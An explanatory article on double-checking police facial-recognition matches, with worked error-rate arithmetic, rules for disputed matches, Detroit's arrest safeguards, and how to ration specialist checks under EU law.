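The accuracy of a human check also depends on who does it. Robertson, a psychologist at the University of Strathclyde, reports that people make errors in about 20% of face-matching decisions in favourable laboratory conditions, and more during long shifts or under time pressure. In evidence to the UK Parliament, researchers say that the ability to recognise faces is a stable trait that varies from person to person. They recommend using tests of this ability to select operators, as well as training them.

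Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the database contains the right person in half of them. The first checker confirms the right person in 400 of those 500 searches and a lookalike in 100 of the other 500, so one in five confirmed matches is wrong. (For simplicity, the checker never picks a lookalike when the right person is on the list.) An independent second checker with the same error rates would confirm 320 of the correct matches and 20 of the wrong ones, so one in 17 matches confirmed by both would be wrong. If the second checker copied the first, one in five would still be wrong.

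### Settling a disputed match

The two checkers would disagree about 160 of the 500 matches, of which 80 would be correct and 80 wrong. A third checker of the same ability would confirm 64 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones. One in five of the matches confirmed by the third checker would therefore be wrong, which is no better than relying on a single checker.

When checkers are equally good and equally likely to make either kind of mistake, an objection cancels out a confirmation. A match that two people confirm and a third rejects therefore has only as much support as a match that a single checker has confirmed, even though it may satisfy a rule that demands two confirmations.

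The supervisor should therefore label such a match as disputed and let investigators use it only to look for other evidence. If the third checker doesn't confirm it, the police should drop it as a lead. The first two checkers can discuss the case once all three have locked their decisions, but the dispute should stay in the file.

If the first two checkers agree, the supervisor does an open check of the file. Detroit's report form has a good list of what to check: the original and edited photographs, anything that makes the image less reliable, the date of the candidate's picture, and the number of other pictures of that person in the database. If the database holds five recent pictures of someone and the search returned only an old one, that is a reason to doubt the match.

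The supervisor can also look at the software's score at this stage, as long as a high score can't reinstate a match that the checkers rejected. The researchers who gave evidence to the UK Parliament say that combining the judgements of several people and algorithms gives the best accuracy. But the software chose the candidates, so its score is not independent evidence about them.

Two blind checkers can still choose the same convincing lookalike, and so can a witness. Under Detroit's rules, a face match and a witness who picks the same person from a set of photographs are not enough for an arrest, even together. The police also need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. This protects against a mistake that everyone who looks at the face might share.

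An arrest also calls for a joint check, because releasing someone later doesn't undo it. The investigator and a supervisor should each read the file and identify the person to be arrested and the evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face. They can then compare their answers and decide together. In Detroit, two commanding officers must approve an arrest in writing, but they could sign one after the other without examining the same evidence.

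### When there are too few checkers

A force may not have enough specialists to give every match the full procedure. A full face comparison takes half a day at the Danish National ID Centre, so if two specialists each had to do one for every case, they could finish only two cases a day. The centre also offers a shorter screening and a service for urgent cases. According to Biometric Update, the urgent service can include advice on whether a case needs the full comparison.

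The best way to ration the procedure is by what the police intend to do with the match:

1. **Before an arrest, a search of someone's home or a witness identification**, the match gets the full procedure. If no second checker is available, the police wait or rely on other evidence.
2. **When investigators only want to look through existing records**, one blind comparison may be enough for the time being. The file carries the label "checked once", and the match needs a second check before anyone contacts or follows the person.
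3. **When someone's life is in immediate danger**, police can act on one comparison, but only as far as the danger requires. The second check starts at the same time, and its result goes straight to the officers involved.

In each group, poor images should go first, since checkers are more likely to make mistakes on them. The software's score should not decide the order. A small random sample from the second group should get the full procedure immediately, so the force can see how many wrong matches checkers miss with a single comparison.

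This kind of rationing is lawful in the EU only where the exception to Article 14(5) applies. Otherwise, even looking someone up in another database could count as acting on the identification, so two people would have to confirm the match first. An organisation that can't provide two qualified people would have to run fewer searches.
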